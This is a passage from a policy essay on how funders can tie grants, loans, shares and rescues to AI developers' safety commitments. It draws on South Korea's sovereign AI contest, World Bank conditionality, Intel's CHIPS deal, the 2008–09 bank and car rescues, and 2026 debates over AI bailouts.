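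When a funder ranks developers, some have to lose, so a developer can do all the safety work the funder asked for and still lose its chips to a rival with a better score in mathematics. A minimum safety standard need not have this drawback, because every team can meet it.

### What the contest rewards

Tying payment to any score encourages developers to game it, as staged investment does. LG had the lowest combined benchmark score in the second evaluation. By November, after eight weeks of work, it had released an update that performed more than 70 per cent better across 24 measures by LG's own figures, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. Its score on one test of office tasks rose from 16.9 to 74.6. The update supports two languages, down from ten, and LG did not publish its results on Korean-language tests. The model may really be much better at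 the work these tests represent, but LG clearly focused on the areas where it had lost points.

Experts interviewed in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) warned that developers tune their models to familiar tests. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun, would use a global benchmark only as a pass mark or for at most 20 to 30 per cent of the score. He argued that the national budget would otherwise be spent on improving positions in a foreign ranking. The ministry had given the benchmark 25 per cent, within his range, and LG still had a strong incentive to do well on it.

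The rounds also discourage work that earns few points. If a developer spends one month of a six-month round on safety tests, it loses a sixth of its development time while its rivals keep training. The ministry could remove this disadvantage by having the institute test all the models in the same month, after the teams have submitted them.

### From several teams to one large project

조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI 경쟁 판 바뀐다… ‘프런티어 AI’ 프로젝트로 전환 검토*, reports that the competition's repeated evaluations took time and that dividing the chips among many teams made it hard to keep up with the leading American and Chinese developers. On 2 October 2026 the ministry announced a separate programme to build a frontier model with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The government would take shares in return for its money, and the participating companies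 would have to match it with private funds, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

The existing contest continues, but the Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports doubts about whether the two winners will get the support they were first promised. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*, vice-minister Ryu Je-myung answered complaints by noting that the application guidelines had always said support "may be suspended, depending on the government's budget situation". That clause protects the ministry's budget but, like the termination right proposed for US grants, makes later instalments worth less to a developer. As partial compensation, the ministry plans to invite the three finalists first to join the new programme, which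 gives them another reason to stay in the contest.

One option for the new programme is a single company that combines several developers. This would put enough chips in one place to train a much larger model, but it would remove the rivals that could take over the chips. If the company broke a safety condition, the ministry would have to choose between tolerating the breach and leaving 10,000 chips idle. As a shareholder, the ministry could try to change the company's conduct from inside if its shares carried enough votes. It could also reserve some chips for a second developer.

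The government still has leverage over the new programme because it has not yet chosen a developer. Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports that the ministry will select a lead developer by competitive tender, possibly as early as February 2027, after parliament approves the budget in December. Bae has said the programme is needed partly to respond to cybersecurity threats, so the ministry would have an obvious reason to include security and testing duties in the tender.

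## Funders who pay although conditions are unmet: World Bank loans and the Intel grant

South Korea's science ministry cut off a large company that had broken one of its conditions, but many funders pay even when their conditions are unmet. For years the World Bank paid governments that had not made the reforms they promised. In August 2025 the US government dropped the milestones in its grant to the chipmaker Intel and paid the company $5.7 billion early.

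Holding money back gives a developer a reason to comply only if it believes that the funder would really withhold the money. Let q be the developer's estimate of the chance that a breach would cost it the unpaid part of the grant. It does best to comply if

q(1 − s)G + F ≥ c

In the running example, the grant is worth 500, compliance costs 300 and the future stake is 50. If the funder has paid nothing yet, q, the chance the developer sees of losing the unpaid money if it breaches, must be at least one half for the developer to comply. If the funder has already paid 250, q must be 1, so any doubt that the funder will withhold the rest makes a breach worthwhile. A developer that sees only a one-in-five chance of losing the money will break its promise even if the funder has paid nothing yet.

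### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist economies took little notice of their losses because they expected the state to cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations of it were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can have the same problem.

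In their model, a bank lends to an entrepreneur whose project is either good, and finishes after one period, or poor, and needs a second. The bank learns which it is only after it has made the first loan. Suppose each period costs the bank 100 and a poor project eventually returns 130. The bank would never knowingly start a poor project, because it would lose 70. But once it has lent the first 100, it lends another 100, because it would lose the whole 100 if it stopped and loses only 70 if the project finishes.

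Suppose the entrepreneur gains 20 from a finished project and loses 10 from an abandoned one. She applies for the loan because she expects the bank to rescue her. If the bank could bind itself to stop lending, she wouldn't apply and the bank would lose nothing, but once the first 100 is spent, both of them gain if the bank breaks that commitment. A developer that skips the security work on a half-built data centre can expect the government to keep paying for the same reason, provided the unsecured centre will be worth more to the government than the payment needed to finish it. Rescue lending is an extreme case, since the funder has already decided that it can't let the company fail.

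Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing the money between two lenders can make the threat credible. The first bank has only enough money for the first period, so the entrepreneur must go to a second bank for the rest. The second bank cannot see how carefully the first has supervised the project, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank then has less to gain from careful supervision, so it supervises less carefully and the finished project is worth less. If the return falls from 130 to 90, nobody will spend another 100 to get it, so an entrepreneur with a poor project does not apply. But lenders who cut off poor projects in this way also cut off good ones that take a long time to pay off.

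### What predicted reform

In the 1980s, much development aid shifted from roads and dams to structural adjustment loans, which paid governments to change their policies, for example by lowering trade barriers or selling state companies. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) started with 272 such World Bank loans completed between 1980 and 1995 and found nearly all the data they needed for 182.

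The measure of success comes from the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board and not to its managers. The evaluators asked whether the reform had happened, which is a harder test than whether the government had met the listed conditions. They judged that 36 per cent of the programmes had failed. Their ratings involve judgement, but they match the economic record fairly well. Three years after a successful programme ended, inflation was on average almost 33 percentage points lower than at the start.

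| | Successful loans (117) | Failed loans (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that had won an election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of staff time preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time supervising it | 69 | 101 |

Politics inside the borrowing country predicted whether a loan succeeded. Other things being equal, a newly elected government had a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic division made failure more likely. Predictions based on these political factors alone were correct for 75 per cent of loans, modestly better than the 64 per cent achieved by always guessing success.

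The Bank's own efforts made no detectable difference. Loans with more conditions did no better, nor did larger loans. Failed programmes received almost 50 per cent more supervision, mainly because staff gave extra help to programmes already in trouble. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for this, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect on the result. They concluded that donors should look for governments that already want to reform, because donors cannot create such governments.

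That conclusion goes further than the data support. Gunning (2001), in *Rethinking Aid*, points out that the study measured the effect of staff effort, not of the aid itself. Every government in the sample had a loan, so the study cannot show what they would have done without one. Montinola, in *When Does Aid Conditionality Work?*, studied 67 countries from 1980 to 1999 and found that aid did promote fiscal reform in the more democratic ones, and that the effect grew with the level of democracy.

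The study also provides little evidence about conditions that a lender enforces. Dollar and Svensson report that almost all adjustment loans paid out in full even when the borrower had not met the conditions. So q was close to zero for most borrowers, and the model predicts that adding conditions would achieve nothing.

### Kenya's repeated sale of one reform

The best-known example comes from Collier, then head of the World Bank's research group, who wrote in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* (2001) that Kenya's government had sold the same agricultural reform to the Bank five times in 15 years. In Malawi, one condition appeared in seven of eight successive policy papers.

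A government that dislikes a reform has little reason to keep it once the money has arrived. Kenya's government also gained by reversing the reform, because it could then offer it again for another loan. The prospect of future money normally makes a party keep its word, but here it gave the government a reason to break it. Collier argues that the reversals also harmed the government, because private investors also stopped believing its announcements.

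Kenya's record looks better in a World Bank case study, which lists backtracking in only three areas over two decades, including the grain market. Kenya also cut its average tariff from 49 to 17 per cent in the ten years to 1998. Donors did sometimes refuse to pay, as in November 1991, when they suspended general financial support over corruption, political problems and weak reform. They resumed it in mid-1993. From 1993 Kenya freed its foreign exchange market, abolished import licences and removed the last price controls.

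The timing suggests that the suspension helped. But Kenya was also in a financial crisis, with annualised inflation reaching 101 per cent in the second quarter of 1993, and governments often reform in a crisis whatever their donors do. Any effect was temporary. Reform slowed again, the International Monetary Fund suspended a new programme in 1997, and the Bank cancelled a loan in 1998.

### Why donors pay anyway

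Jakob Svensson, who had worked with Dollar on the study of World Bank loans, looked for the cause in how donors budget. *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (Svensson, 2003) points out that most donors first commit a sum to a country and decide later whether to pay it. By then the official in charge has no other use for the money, so withholding it punishes the recipient but helps nobody else, and may look like a failure to spend the budget.

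If this is right, payment would not depend on performance. Svensson tested the prediction on about 200 adjustment programmes and found that governments that carried out their reforms received no larger a share of the promised money than those that did not. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006) adds evidence from Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where many country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of their annual spending in the last two months of the budget year. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed there said promotion depended on how well their past projects had performed.

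Lenders have a further reason to pay, according to Collier. They want their earlier loans repaid, and a government that loses its next loan is less likely to repay them. He cites earlier work by Svensson showing that payments to a country depended more on how much it owed than on whether it had kept the conditions.

As a remedy, Svensson proposes that donors commit one sum to a group of recipients and divide it later by relative performance. An official who withholds money from one government can then give it to another that will use it better, much as South Korea's ministry could move chips between teams. Comparing recipients also helps the donor judge their excuses. If a drought hits five neighbouring countries and four still carry out their reforms, the fifth cannot easily blame the drought for not carrying out its own.

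Critics object that recipients could not plan their budgets if they did not know how much they would get. Svensson replies that the donor could put just part of the money into the pool, and that recipients facing the same shocks would run less risk than they do when a donor judges each one separately. Recipients could also agree not to compete. Svensson assumes they would not and leaves the question to further research, but a pool for AI developers would probably have only three or four members, who could easily all miss the same safety deadline. The donor's managers might also resist, because they would lose some of their discretion.

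### Reforms before payment

Gunning wanted donors to stop paying for promises and reward governments for reforms they had already made. The World Bank has since moved in that direction. In 2004 it replaced adjustment loans with development policy loans, which its board approves only after the government has completed a list of reforms, called prior actions. The Bank therefore pays nothing before those reforms are made and, at least on a first loan, has no half-finished programme to rescue.

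Older loans included both prior actions and conditions for later instalments, so Dollar and Svensson could check whether the balance between the two mattered, and they found no sign that it did. A government that takes the first step to get a loan may have no intention of taking the others. Their evidence stops in 1995, so it does not show how a lender performs when it relies on prior actions alone.

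Gunning lists what can happen when a donor tries to buy a reform. The government may not adopt the reform, may adopt one that it would have adopted anyway, or may adopt one and later reverse it. The donor's money has worked only if the government adopts and keeps a reform that it would otherwise have rejected. Prior actions prevent the donor from paying for a reform that never happens, but a government can still be paid for a reform it had already planned, or reverse the reform after the payment.

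A government can also complete a prior action formally without changing what it does. Zambia formally abolished price controls under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund but kept enforcing them. A lender under pressure to spend can also accept an easy action, so that the government acts before it is paid but commits to little.

Prior actions therefore suit AI safety measures that are expensive to undo. A developer that has rebuilt its data centre to keep out spies gains little by removing the protections after it is paid. But it can drop a testing policy a month after adopting it, so a funder that wants the testing to continue still needs penalties or later instalments.

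### Intel's award under the CHIPS Act

Intel is the largest American company that both designs and makes advanced processors. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidised chipmaking in the United States. According to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), the government awarded Intel $3.2 billion in September 2024 for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces, and $7.9 billion that November for its commercial plants.

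The November agreement released the money as Intel reached milestones in its plants, and required Intel to share some of the cash from these projects with the Commerce Department and follow workforce policies. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. It had lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter and had said it would slow construction in Ohio. ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) says the losses made it doubtful that Intel could keep meeting the terms without help.

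On 22 August 2025 Intel and the government agreed to turn the rest of the award into shares. Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion, made up of the $5.7 billion it had not yet paid for the commercial plants and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. In return the government would get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at about 20 per cent below the market price.

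Intel (2025) disclosed that the two sides amended the funding agreement five days later to remove the project milestones and some other conditions on payment. Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025) reported that Intel had received the $5.7 billion and issued 274.6 million of the shares. *Intel amends funding agreement with US government, receives $5.7 billion disbursement* adds that Intel certified it had already spent at least $7.87 billion on eligible costs, so the government was not paying for plants that were only planned.

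| Term | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Project milestones | Removed |
| Sharing cash from the projects with the government | Removed |
| Workforce policies | Mostly removed, except where the law requires them |
| No CHIPS money for dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Limits on selling control of the company | Kept |
| Limits on expanding in certain countries | Kept |
| Secure Enclave work | Kept |

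The Commerce Department could remove the milestones because it had set them by contract, but it could not waive the limits on buybacks and foreign expansion, which come from the CHIPS Act itself. A funder that fears its successors will be more lenient should therefore try to get the most important safety conditions into the statute that provides the money.

### Leverage or ownership

On one reading, this was a soft budget constraint: Intel was struggling with the terms, and the government paid early instead of stopping payment because it did not want America's main chipmaker to fail. The August deal also cancelled the government's right to claw back the first $2.2 billion. After that, the government could still withhold the Secure Enclave money, but it had no payment left that it could use to influence when Intel finished a commercial plant.

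On the other reading, the government got a good price for dropping its conditions, and Intel gave up a lot to escape them. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lender that is lenient only reduces its loss. Here the government received a tenth of Intel's shares, worth about $11 billion at the market price, for $8.9 billion that it had already promised to give away. The following month, Nvidia agreed to buy Intel shares at $23.28 each, about 13 per cent more than the government had paid.

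But the government's shares gain value when Intel profits, whether or not Intel builds the plants that the milestone payments rewarded. Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing a plant would lose Intel $2 billion before subsidies, and that Intel gets a $3 billion milestone payment only if it finishes. Intel finishes the plant because the payment exceeds the loss. If Intel gets the $3 billion either way, it abandons the plant, and the government, as a 9.9 per cent shareholder, gains about $200 million from the decision that the milestone payment was meant to prevent.

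The government also has little control over Intel, since it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* (Varney, 2026), the economist Steven Kaplan, whose research on venture capital contracts appears above, argues that governments make poor investors because they lack good information, decide for political reasons and do not pay their staff for results. Varney thinks it is too early to judge the investments of Trump's second term. Shares would also be a poor substitute for conditions if the company failed, since creditors come before shareholders in a bankruptcy.

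The deal does contain one condition, which takes the form of stock warrants. The government can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. Using the warrants would cost the other shareholders roughly $1.2 billion if Intel's shares traded at $25, and $4.8 billion if they traded at $40. The government thus exchanged its leverage over individual plants for a share of the profits, but kept some leverage over whether Intel remains a manufacturer.

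### From borrowers to AI developers

When donors suspended their support in 1991, Kenya could not replace the money by selling shares, as a leading AI developer can. Threatening to withhold money puts strong pressure on a poor country, but lenders are often reluctant to carry out the threat. A funder may be quite willing to stop paying a rich developer, which can then raise the money elsewhere. Withholding works best against a developer that needs the funder's money and has rivals that could use the same grant.

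A company's promises are also easier to enforce in court than a government's promises about its own policies. A large enough penalty can therefore make the company comply even if q is zero. The World Bank had no such penalty, so its failures do not prove that an AI safety contract would fail.

Dollar and Svensson's advice to choose willing partners applies only partly to AI developers. If a government refuses to reform, an aid agency can help people in another country instead. But if a funder supports only careful developers, the public is still exposed to the careless ones, who need safety conditions most. A careful developer may nonetheless want to sign a binding commitment to reassure customers and regulators, though this will reassure them only if the funder punishes other signatories that break their commitments.

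Agencies that fund AI developers will probably face similar pressure to spend. An agency that measures its success by the number of data centres opened, as an aid agency does by the money it pays out, will be reluctant to stop a payment over a missed safety test. It can reduce this pressure by having a separate body judge compliance and paying only if that body approves. The World Bank also gave its evaluations to a separate body, but those evaluators reported only after the Bank had paid out the money.

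Warrants like Intel's could also make a threat believable. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion gives the government the right to buy 5 per cent of it for $2.5 billion if it breaks a safety commitment. Ignoring the effect of the new shares on the price, a breach would cost the other owners $2.5 billion. If the developer grows to be worth $1 trillion, a breach would cost them $47.5 billion, while losing an instalment of fixed size would matter less to the developer as it grew. The government would also make money by carrying out the threat, whereas a funder that abandons a half-built data centre loses money. An independent party would have to decide whether a breach had occurred, as with a forfeited instalment that returns to the funder.

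## Rescue money: banks and car makers in 2008 and 2009, and AI companies in 2026

Intel was losing money when the US government paid it early, but it was not about to close. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government dealt with companies that might have failed within weeks. It used the same fund to rescue large banks and two car makers, but on very different terms. In 2026, as AI shares and bonds fell, politicians began to argue over whether AI companies should ever get similar help.

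### Capital for the banks

Congress created the fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), on 3 October 2008 and let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion. Ten days later the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine large banks and asked them to accept a combined $125 billion of capital. He had written in his notes for the meeting that regulators would make any reluctant bank take the money. All nine agreed the same day.

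The Treasury received preferred shares, which paid a dividend of 5 per cent a year, rising to 9 per cent after five years. It also got warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15 per cent of its investment. The banks had to limit severance pay for top executives and could not raise their dividends for three years without permission. The terms did not require them to lend the money or take fewer risks.

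Paulson kept the terms light partly because he wanted every large bank to take part. If only weak banks had accepted, investors would have fled from them. The fund's Congressional Oversight Panel estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had received assets worth about $66 for every $100 it spent on the fund's ten largest investments of 2008.

The contracts did contain one useful clause, which let the Treasury change any term if a later federal law required it. Congress used this clause in February 2009, after public anger over bonuses. At the largest recipients, the 25 best-paid people could receive bonuses only in restricted shares worth up to a third of their total pay. But the same law also let banks repay the money once they had consulted their regulator and the Treasury, whereas the original contracts had made them wait three years or raise new share capital first. In June 2009 ten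 large banks repaid $68 billion and were no longer bound by the pay rules.

As an investment, the programme did well. The Treasury put about $205 billion into 707 banks and got back roughly $227 billion.

### Loans for the car makers

General Motors (GM) and Chrysler also asked for help in late 2008. A rescue bill failed in the Senate on 11 December, when GM expected to run out of cash within weeks. On 19 December President George W. Bush announced TARP loans of $13.4 billion to GM, in three parts, and $4 billion to Chrysler.

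Each company had until 17 February to submit a plan to become viable. The loan terms set targets for the plans, such as cutting unsecured debt by two thirds and bringing labour costs into line with those of foreign-owned plants in the United States. The government could demand its money back if it had not approved a plan by 31 March.

In their plans, GM asked for up to $16.6 billion more and Chrysler for another $5 billion. On 30 March President Barack Obama's administration rejected both plans. It gave GM 60 days to write a tougher one and Chrysler 30 days to complete an alliance with the Italian car maker Fiat. GM's chief executive resigned at the government's request. Chrysler entered bankruptcy on 30 April and GM on 1 June, and the government paid to keep both running while the courts reorganised them. GM's old shareholders lost almost everything, and the Treasury took about 61 per cent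 of the new company.

The Chrysler deal also used milestones. Fiat received 20 per cent of the new company and could earn another 15 per cent in three equal steps. One step required Chrysler to prepare a 40-mile-per-gallon car for production in America. Fiat had completed all three by January 2012. The deal shows that a government can write a public goal into a rescue, although fuel economy is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

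The Treasury recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it put into GM, and $11.2 billion of the $12.5 billion it committed to Chrysler.

### How much the order mattered

The government paid the banks before it set strict terms, but that alone does not explain why it treated them more leniently than the car makers. The car makers also had public money in hand before the government settled its hardest terms. GM had already received the full $13.4 billion when the government rejected its plan. The government's right to demand repayment was worth little, because GM had spent the money.

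The government had leverage over GM because the company needed more money. The first loans were only 27 per cent of what GM eventually received, whereas JPMorgan Chase got all of its $25 billion on one day and never needed another payment.

Citigroup and Bank of America are a better test, because they started on the same terms as JPMorgan but soon needed more help.

| | JPMorgan Chase | Citigroup and Bank of America | GM |
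|---|---|---|---|
| First public money | $25 billion | $25 billion each, including $10 billion for Merrill Lynch, which Bank of America was buying | $13.4 billion |
| Further public money | None | $20 billion each | $36.1 billion |
| Terms attached to the further money | None | An 8 per cent dividend to the Treasury, government approval of executive pay, almost no dividends for ordinary shareholders | New management, bankruptcy, majority public ownership |
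| End of the support | Repaid in June 2009 | Bank of America repaid in December 2009, and the government sold its last Citigroup shares a year later | Government sold its last shares in December 2013 |

The government later imposed stricter terms on the two banks that came back for more, as the bargaining model would predict.

The companies also differed in how easily they could replace public money. In an invented example, the pay rules cost a bank 10, while replacing public capital with private money costs it 60 in October 2008, when few investors would buy bank shares, but only 5 by June 2009. The bank would accept the rules in October and repay in June to escape them. GM could not do this, because no private lender would finance it even in bankruptcy. The fund's inspector general found in 2011 that executives at Citigroup and Bank of America had been keen to escape the pay limits, and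 that regulators had relaxed their own conditions for letting large banks repay. A safety duty attached to rescue money should therefore continue after the company repays.

The car makers also had reason to believe the government might refuse to rescue them. Steven Rattner, who led the government's work on the industry, later said Obama's advisers were closely divided over whether to save Chrysler. Bankruptcy then let the government impose losses on owners and creditors without closing the factories, which reduced the soft budget constraint problem.

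### Falling AI shares and strained credit

The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, fell 10 per cent in the week to 20 November 2026, its worst week since March 2020. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) gives several causes. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive, and Democrats who promised tougher AI regulation had won both houses of Congress.

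Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. Its shares fell another 14 per cent on 20 November after Reuters reported that regulators were examining its accounts, according to NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*. The board reinstated Huang by 23 November, under pressure from President Trump. AI shares rebounded that morning, but the companies that had borrowed most were still in debt.

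CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, owes about $50 billion. Horowitz, a conservative columnist who opposes any rescue, cites a Reuters report that the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached 1,314 basis points, or $13.14 for every $100 insured. If lenders expected to recover 40 per cent after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. He also cites the International Monetary Fund's count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. These deals combined about $300 billion of share purchases with $650 billion of debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a customer fails, a supplier that has invested in it loses both the investment and the orders.

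The companies under most strain may not be the ones that train the most powerful models. Anthropic had just raised about $105 billion, so it looked more like JPMorgan in June 2009 than like GM. The government would have more leverage in rescuing a company like CoreWeave, but CoreWeave does not control its customers' models. To cover those models, the rescue contract would need to pass safety duties on to the customers, as a federal lease does.

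### Government shares in AI companies

Before the market fell, American officials were already considering public ownership for other reasons. In June 2026 they were weighing a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares and might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* cited reports in July that OpenAI's idea was for it and other leading developers to contribute 5 per cent each.

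Trump said in October that he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but he ruled out nationalising the leading developers (Sen, *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*). In late November he said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid (Townhall, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, 2026).

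A government can get shares in a company without rescuing it if the government controls something else the company needs. Intel's board papers, which became public through a shareholder lawsuit, include a Commerce Department lawyer's warning against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and advice that "rejection will have consequences" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The government asked Intel for shares, but with that much leverage over an AI developer, it could demand safety duties.

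Owning shares in AI developers might even make it harder for the government to impose safety rules, because it would lose money if a pause in training cut a developer's value. Paying dividends to households would spread that loss among voters, who might then oppose the pause.

Critics have focused on other conflicts of interest. The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute analysis reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven objects that a government should not own some of the competitors in an industry it regulates. Trump also holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

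### Positions on a rescue

Many people who have taken a public position on rescuing AI companies oppose it altogether. On 28 October Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters announced a resolution against rescuing AI companies, or banks that fail because of their exposure to AI. The resolution would express the House's opinion but would not be binding (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). It opposes emergency loans, share purchases and debt guarantees, and calls for insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for executives who took excessive risks to pay penalties and give up their gains (Casar 2026).

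Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors the executive branch, wants lawmakers to promise "not one dollar more". In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) had argued that the bank rescue damaged Obama's presidency because voters thought he had protected bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. Horowitz reaches the same conclusion from the right, where anger at the bank rescue helped start the Tea Party movement.

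A government can also help a struggling industry without a visible rescue. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They classify a pending bill on construction permits as covert, along with a White House request in November that agencies limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. Covert help can leave a funder with less leverage than an overt bailout, because companies may benefit from a general change in the rules without signing anything.

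Fewer people openly argue for rescuing AI companies in exchange for ownership. Trump did not propose government stakes as a way to save failing companies, and Sanders, who wants the government to own half of the leading developers, has told them they "won't be bailed out". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full public ownership because he thinks the technology is too dangerous to leave with its current owners.

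### The missing safety condition

As of early December 2026, no member of Congress, senior official or leading AI company is publicly known to have proposed binding safety commitments as a condition of rescue. The nearest proposal was about share listings. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI wait to list until Congress had created a system of licensing, independent safety evaluation and liability. This would have withheld something the developers wanted until the duties existed, but Anthropic listed in November without waiting.

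Politicians who reject every rescue have a reason not to discuss the terms of one, because doing so would suggest they might agree to it. Supporters of regulation also want rules that apply to every developer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for instance, supports compulsory audits for all companies building the most advanced models, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Supporters of regulation could fairly object that a rescue condition would bind only the developers that ran out of money.

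Safety terms would still be needed if the government refused a rescue. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want the best price for its chips and model weights, and the highest bidder might have weaker security or no interest in testing. The Casar resolution calls for bankruptcies to promote competition, support workers and consumers, and put pension savers first. Congress could also require any buyer of an advanced model to take on the seller's safety duties.

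### Drafting terms before a crisis

Congress passed the TARP law two weeks after Paulson first proposed it, and the nine banks agreed to their terms in an afternoon. A government working that fast can copy standard conditions on dividends and pay, but there is no standard AI safety contract. Someone would have to decide which models the contract covered, who would test them and what the penalty for a breach would be.

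Suppose a failing company loses 40 units of its value to the public each week it goes without money, and safety terms are worth 120 units. If the terms take five weeks to negotiate, the delay loses 200 units, so the government does better to pay without them. If a ready draft cuts the talks to one week, the delay loses only 40 units, and the government does better to insist on the terms.

A government that has no safety terms drafted when an AI company needs rescuing could copy the car loans of December 2008, which kept GM and Chrysler operating for three months while officials studied their plans. The first loan would need to be small relative to the whole rescue, and its contract should make further money conditional on safety terms.

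Such terms would be most secure in a new statute, and a rescue might well need one. TARP's authority to make new investments ended in 2010. A reform that year limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers and barred loans to insolvent ones. But the Trump administration has bought company stakes without asking Congress, so it might try to arrange a rescue the same way. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses from January 2027, but not enough votes to override a veto alone. A rescue law with binding safety duties would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

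The main objection to publishing rescue terms is that they could encourage the borrowing that makes a rescue necessary. The Casar resolution similarly argues that support without serious accountability in 2008 encouraged excessive risk-taking. Suppose an expansion has a 70 per cent chance of earning a company's owners 100 and a 30 per cent chance of losing them 300. They would lose 20 on average, so they don't build. If they know the government would cover 200 of the loss in return for terms that cost them 50, they would gain 25 on average, so they go ahead.

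The size of this effect depends on what the owners already expect. If they think the government would save them anyway, as many bankers did before 2008, publishing strict terms makes the gamble less attractive. In the example, terms that cost the owners 150 turn an average gain of 25 into an average loss of 5. Letting a testing institute examine a model would probably cost far less, so safety duties alone would not discourage the gamble. The published terms would also have to hurt owners and managers directly, as the terms of GM's rescue did when shareholders lost almost everything and the chief executive lost his job.

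## Permits, preemption and binding AI safety rules in the US Congress

No politician has publicly offered to rescue an AI company in exchange for safety commitments, but the leading developers have already made such commitments to the White House without getting anything in return. Those commitments are voluntary, and members of Congress have proposed laws that would make some of them binding. Two concessions from Congress could help such a law pass: faster construction permits and preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In December 2026, Congress granted the faster permits without asking for any AI safety duties.

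### Promises made for nothing

In 2023 President Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. They received no grant or permit in return, and the White House had no penalty for a company that broke a commitment.

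*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

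The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, or eight of a possible 48 points. Only five of the 16 scored any points: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A low score may only mean that a company disclosed little, because just one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. Companies have good reason to hide the details of their defences against theft, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. The scores also don't measure how the companies would have behaved if they had been paid or could have been fined. But the White House created no way to check compliance, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them. If a funder paid for promises as vague as those of 2023, it could not tell whether a company had broken them and whether to stop paying.

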